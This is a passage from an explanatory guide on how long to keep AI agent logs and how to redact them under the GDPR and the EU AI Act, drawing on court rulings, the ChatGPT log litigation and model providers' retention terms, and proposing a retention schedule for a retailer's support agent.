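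Article 25 requires companies to build these principles into their systems and, by default, to use only the personal data needed for each purpose. This default also covers how long they store the data and who can access it. Recording the full content of every run and letting all engineers read it would be hard to reconcile with this default. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, and gives pseudonymisation and encryption as examples.

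A log entry about Ana's blood-glucose monitor may count as health data, which Article 9 prohibits companies from using unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An engineer who turns a customer's trace into a test case is using it for a new purpose. Unless the customer has consented, the retailer must first consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the customer, and whether safeguards such as pseudonymisation are in place.

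Article 17 lets people ask a company to erase their data. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions, including data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. If Ana asks for erasure, the retailer can use its master key to find her pseudonym in each run. Her neighbour, M. Osei, has the same right but isn't in the customer table, so the retailer would have to search the raw traces for the name. Short retention periods make such requests much easier to handle.

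### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk, monitor how it operates, and follow its performance after it goes on sale.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the log is for but not which fields it must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Its logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result, so redacting all personal data from these logs would break the law.

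The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 19 places the same duty on providers, the companies that supply the system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an online copy of the Act, still gives an outdated starting date of August 2026 for Article 19.

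The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices

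Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems intended for their use. The wording of the three logging articles hasn't changed, since the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) omits them, going from Article 11 to Article 17 and then to Articles 25 and 27.

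The six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise, and the Omnibus confirms that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from the law blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This seems right for the events that Article 12 covers. But the minimum doesn't justify keeping every message in full for six months, because the GDPR permits processing under a legal obligation only to the extent necessary to meet that obligation.

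Metadata alone may still not be enough. If a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, a log of times and tool names couldn't show whether the agent had confused two applicants, which is the kind of fault that metadata did not reveal in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The company would probably need to keep pseudonymised content for the full six months too.

The retailer's support agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, since answering questions about parcels isn't one of the listed uses. That could change if the retailer also used it to decide which customers may buy on credit. Otherwise, the Act doesn't require the retailer to keep logs for at least six months, but the GDPR's limits still apply.

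### When pseudonymised traces are still personal data

Under the GDPR, data is pseudonymised if nobody can link it to a particular person without additional information, and the company keeps that information separately and protects it. Here, the additional information is the master key. Because the retailer has the key, the traces are still personal data in its hands. The monitoring service has the traces but not the key.

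The EU's highest court considered a similar situation in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent pseudonymised versions of some comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them.

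The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling of 4 September 2025, which made three points:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any further analysis of its content or effects.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases. It may not be for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned.
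- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data. What the recipient can do makes no difference.

The court sent the case back to the lower court. Its ruling applied the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR has identical definitions, so the ruling is relevant to private companies too. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, whether data is personal for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person.

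Applied to the support agent, the ruling would probably lead to these results.

| What the retailer sends | Personal data for the retailer? | Personal data for the monitoring service? |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | Yes | Yes |
| Pseudonymised traces with customers' messages | Yes | Probably, for at least some customers |
| Tool names, times and a random run number | Yes, if it can link the run to a ticket | Probably not |
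| Daily totals for all customers | Usually not | Usually not |

The second row is difficult because some redacted traces still identify the customer, even when the retailer withholds the key. The monitoring service can't tell in advance which traces these are, so it's safer for both companies to treat all redacted traces as personal data.

The retailer would still have to tell customers in its privacy notice that such a service receives their data, even if the service couldn't identify anyone, because the retailer can identify Ana when she writes and her complaint expresses her opinion.

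This could change if the GDPR is amended. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the GDPR with the amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, which are separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data, so the court's ruling is the best guide for now.

### The ChatGPT logs

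A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, this included temporary chats and those users had deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in June and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved.

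The next dispute was over how much OpenAI had to hand over. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce 20 million conversations. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Law360 reports that Wang believed OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its "exhaustive de-identification" of the chats did not adequately protect users.

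Wang refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), and Stein upheld the orders in January 2026. Both judges rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the news organisations' work instead of producing the whole sample, the ABA Journal reports. In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

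The judges weighed de-identification together with the protective order, which restricts what the other side may do with the logs. A court can find the combination adequate without deciding that nobody could identify the users. De-identification may have led to a larger disclosure, because it weakened OpenAI's privacy argument against handing over the whole sample.

A European company cannot treat a US order to keep logs as a legal obligation that justifies processing under the GDPR, because such an obligation must come from EU or member state law. The company would have to rely on another ground, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself, and weigh that against its customers' interests.

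### The model provider's copy

If the retailer masks its traces after the model call, the model provider has already received the original text. The provider keeps that copy under its own terms, so the retailer's deletion schedule doesn't apply to it.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that the company considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, including Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work.

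Anthropic's staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

Other data follows different rules, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes.

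| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs of Fable models | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations flagged by safety systems | Up to 2 years |
| Claude Managed Agents transcripts | Until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts them |
| Files uploaded through the Files API | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Company transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines | 6 years by default, or a period the company sets |

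The last row applies to records available through Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for company administrators. A company that sets its own logs to expire after 30 days could easily overlook it.

Some customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or outputs after it returns a response. They normally have to give this up to use a Fable model, but they can do so for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Amazon Bedrock similarly blocks a request if the customer has turned off the retention that the model requires, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

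Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let companies keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until they can use it, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for internal business applications. An agent that talks to the public may not qualify, so the retailer should ask before relying on this exception.

The provider may keep a copy, so a lookup tool that returns only the details the agent needs is more useful than any later redaction. The provider still holds those details for the agreed period, and the retailer has to include that period when it tells customers how long their data is kept.

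### A retention schedule

A workable schedule sets separate retention periods for event metadata, redacted content and sealed raw content, because a single period would be either too long for Ana's address or too short for investigating a slow attack. The periods below are examples for the retailer, not legal requirements.

| Part of the log | Contents | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
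| Event metadata | Run number, times, tool names, model and tool versions, hosts contacted, proxy decisions | Engineers and security staff | 12 months |
| Redacted content | Messages, tool results and replies, with pseudonyms that change each run | Engineers | 90 days |
| Sealed raw content | The full trace, encrypted | Investigators, with approval | 30 days |

The metadata is kept longest because it contains the least information about customers and can show when an attack began. It should leave out full web addresses and exact row counts, since either can identify someone. A company with a high-risk system would have to keep the required events for at least six months, along with any redacted content needed to understand them.

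For 12 months, the retailer should also keep its separate record of which customer rows each run read, in case it discovers a leak after the raw trace has been deleted.

Deleting a trace doesn't remove it from backups. The retailer can encrypt each day's sealed copies with a different key and destroy that key after 30 days, which makes them unreadable even in backups. It can also change the master key for pseudonyms every month and destroy the old one when that month's last redacted traces expire. Neither method helps if somebody has copied the key or exported a decrypted trace.

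Lawsuits, regulators' orders and suspected leaks all require exceptions to routine deletion. For example, the Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies whose AI systems it supervises to keep data that the office needs to check their compliance. The retailer therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for particular runs, with a named owner and a review date for each hold. The held traces should stay sealed, because a duty to preserve them doesn't give engineers a reason to read them.

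The schedule also has to cover the monitoring service, the evaluation sets and the model provider, each with its own deletion date. The retailer can test most of the schedule with an invented customer. After 30 days, nobody should be able to open that customer's raw trace, and after 90 days, a search of the monitoring service and the evaluation sets should find none of the customer's messages.
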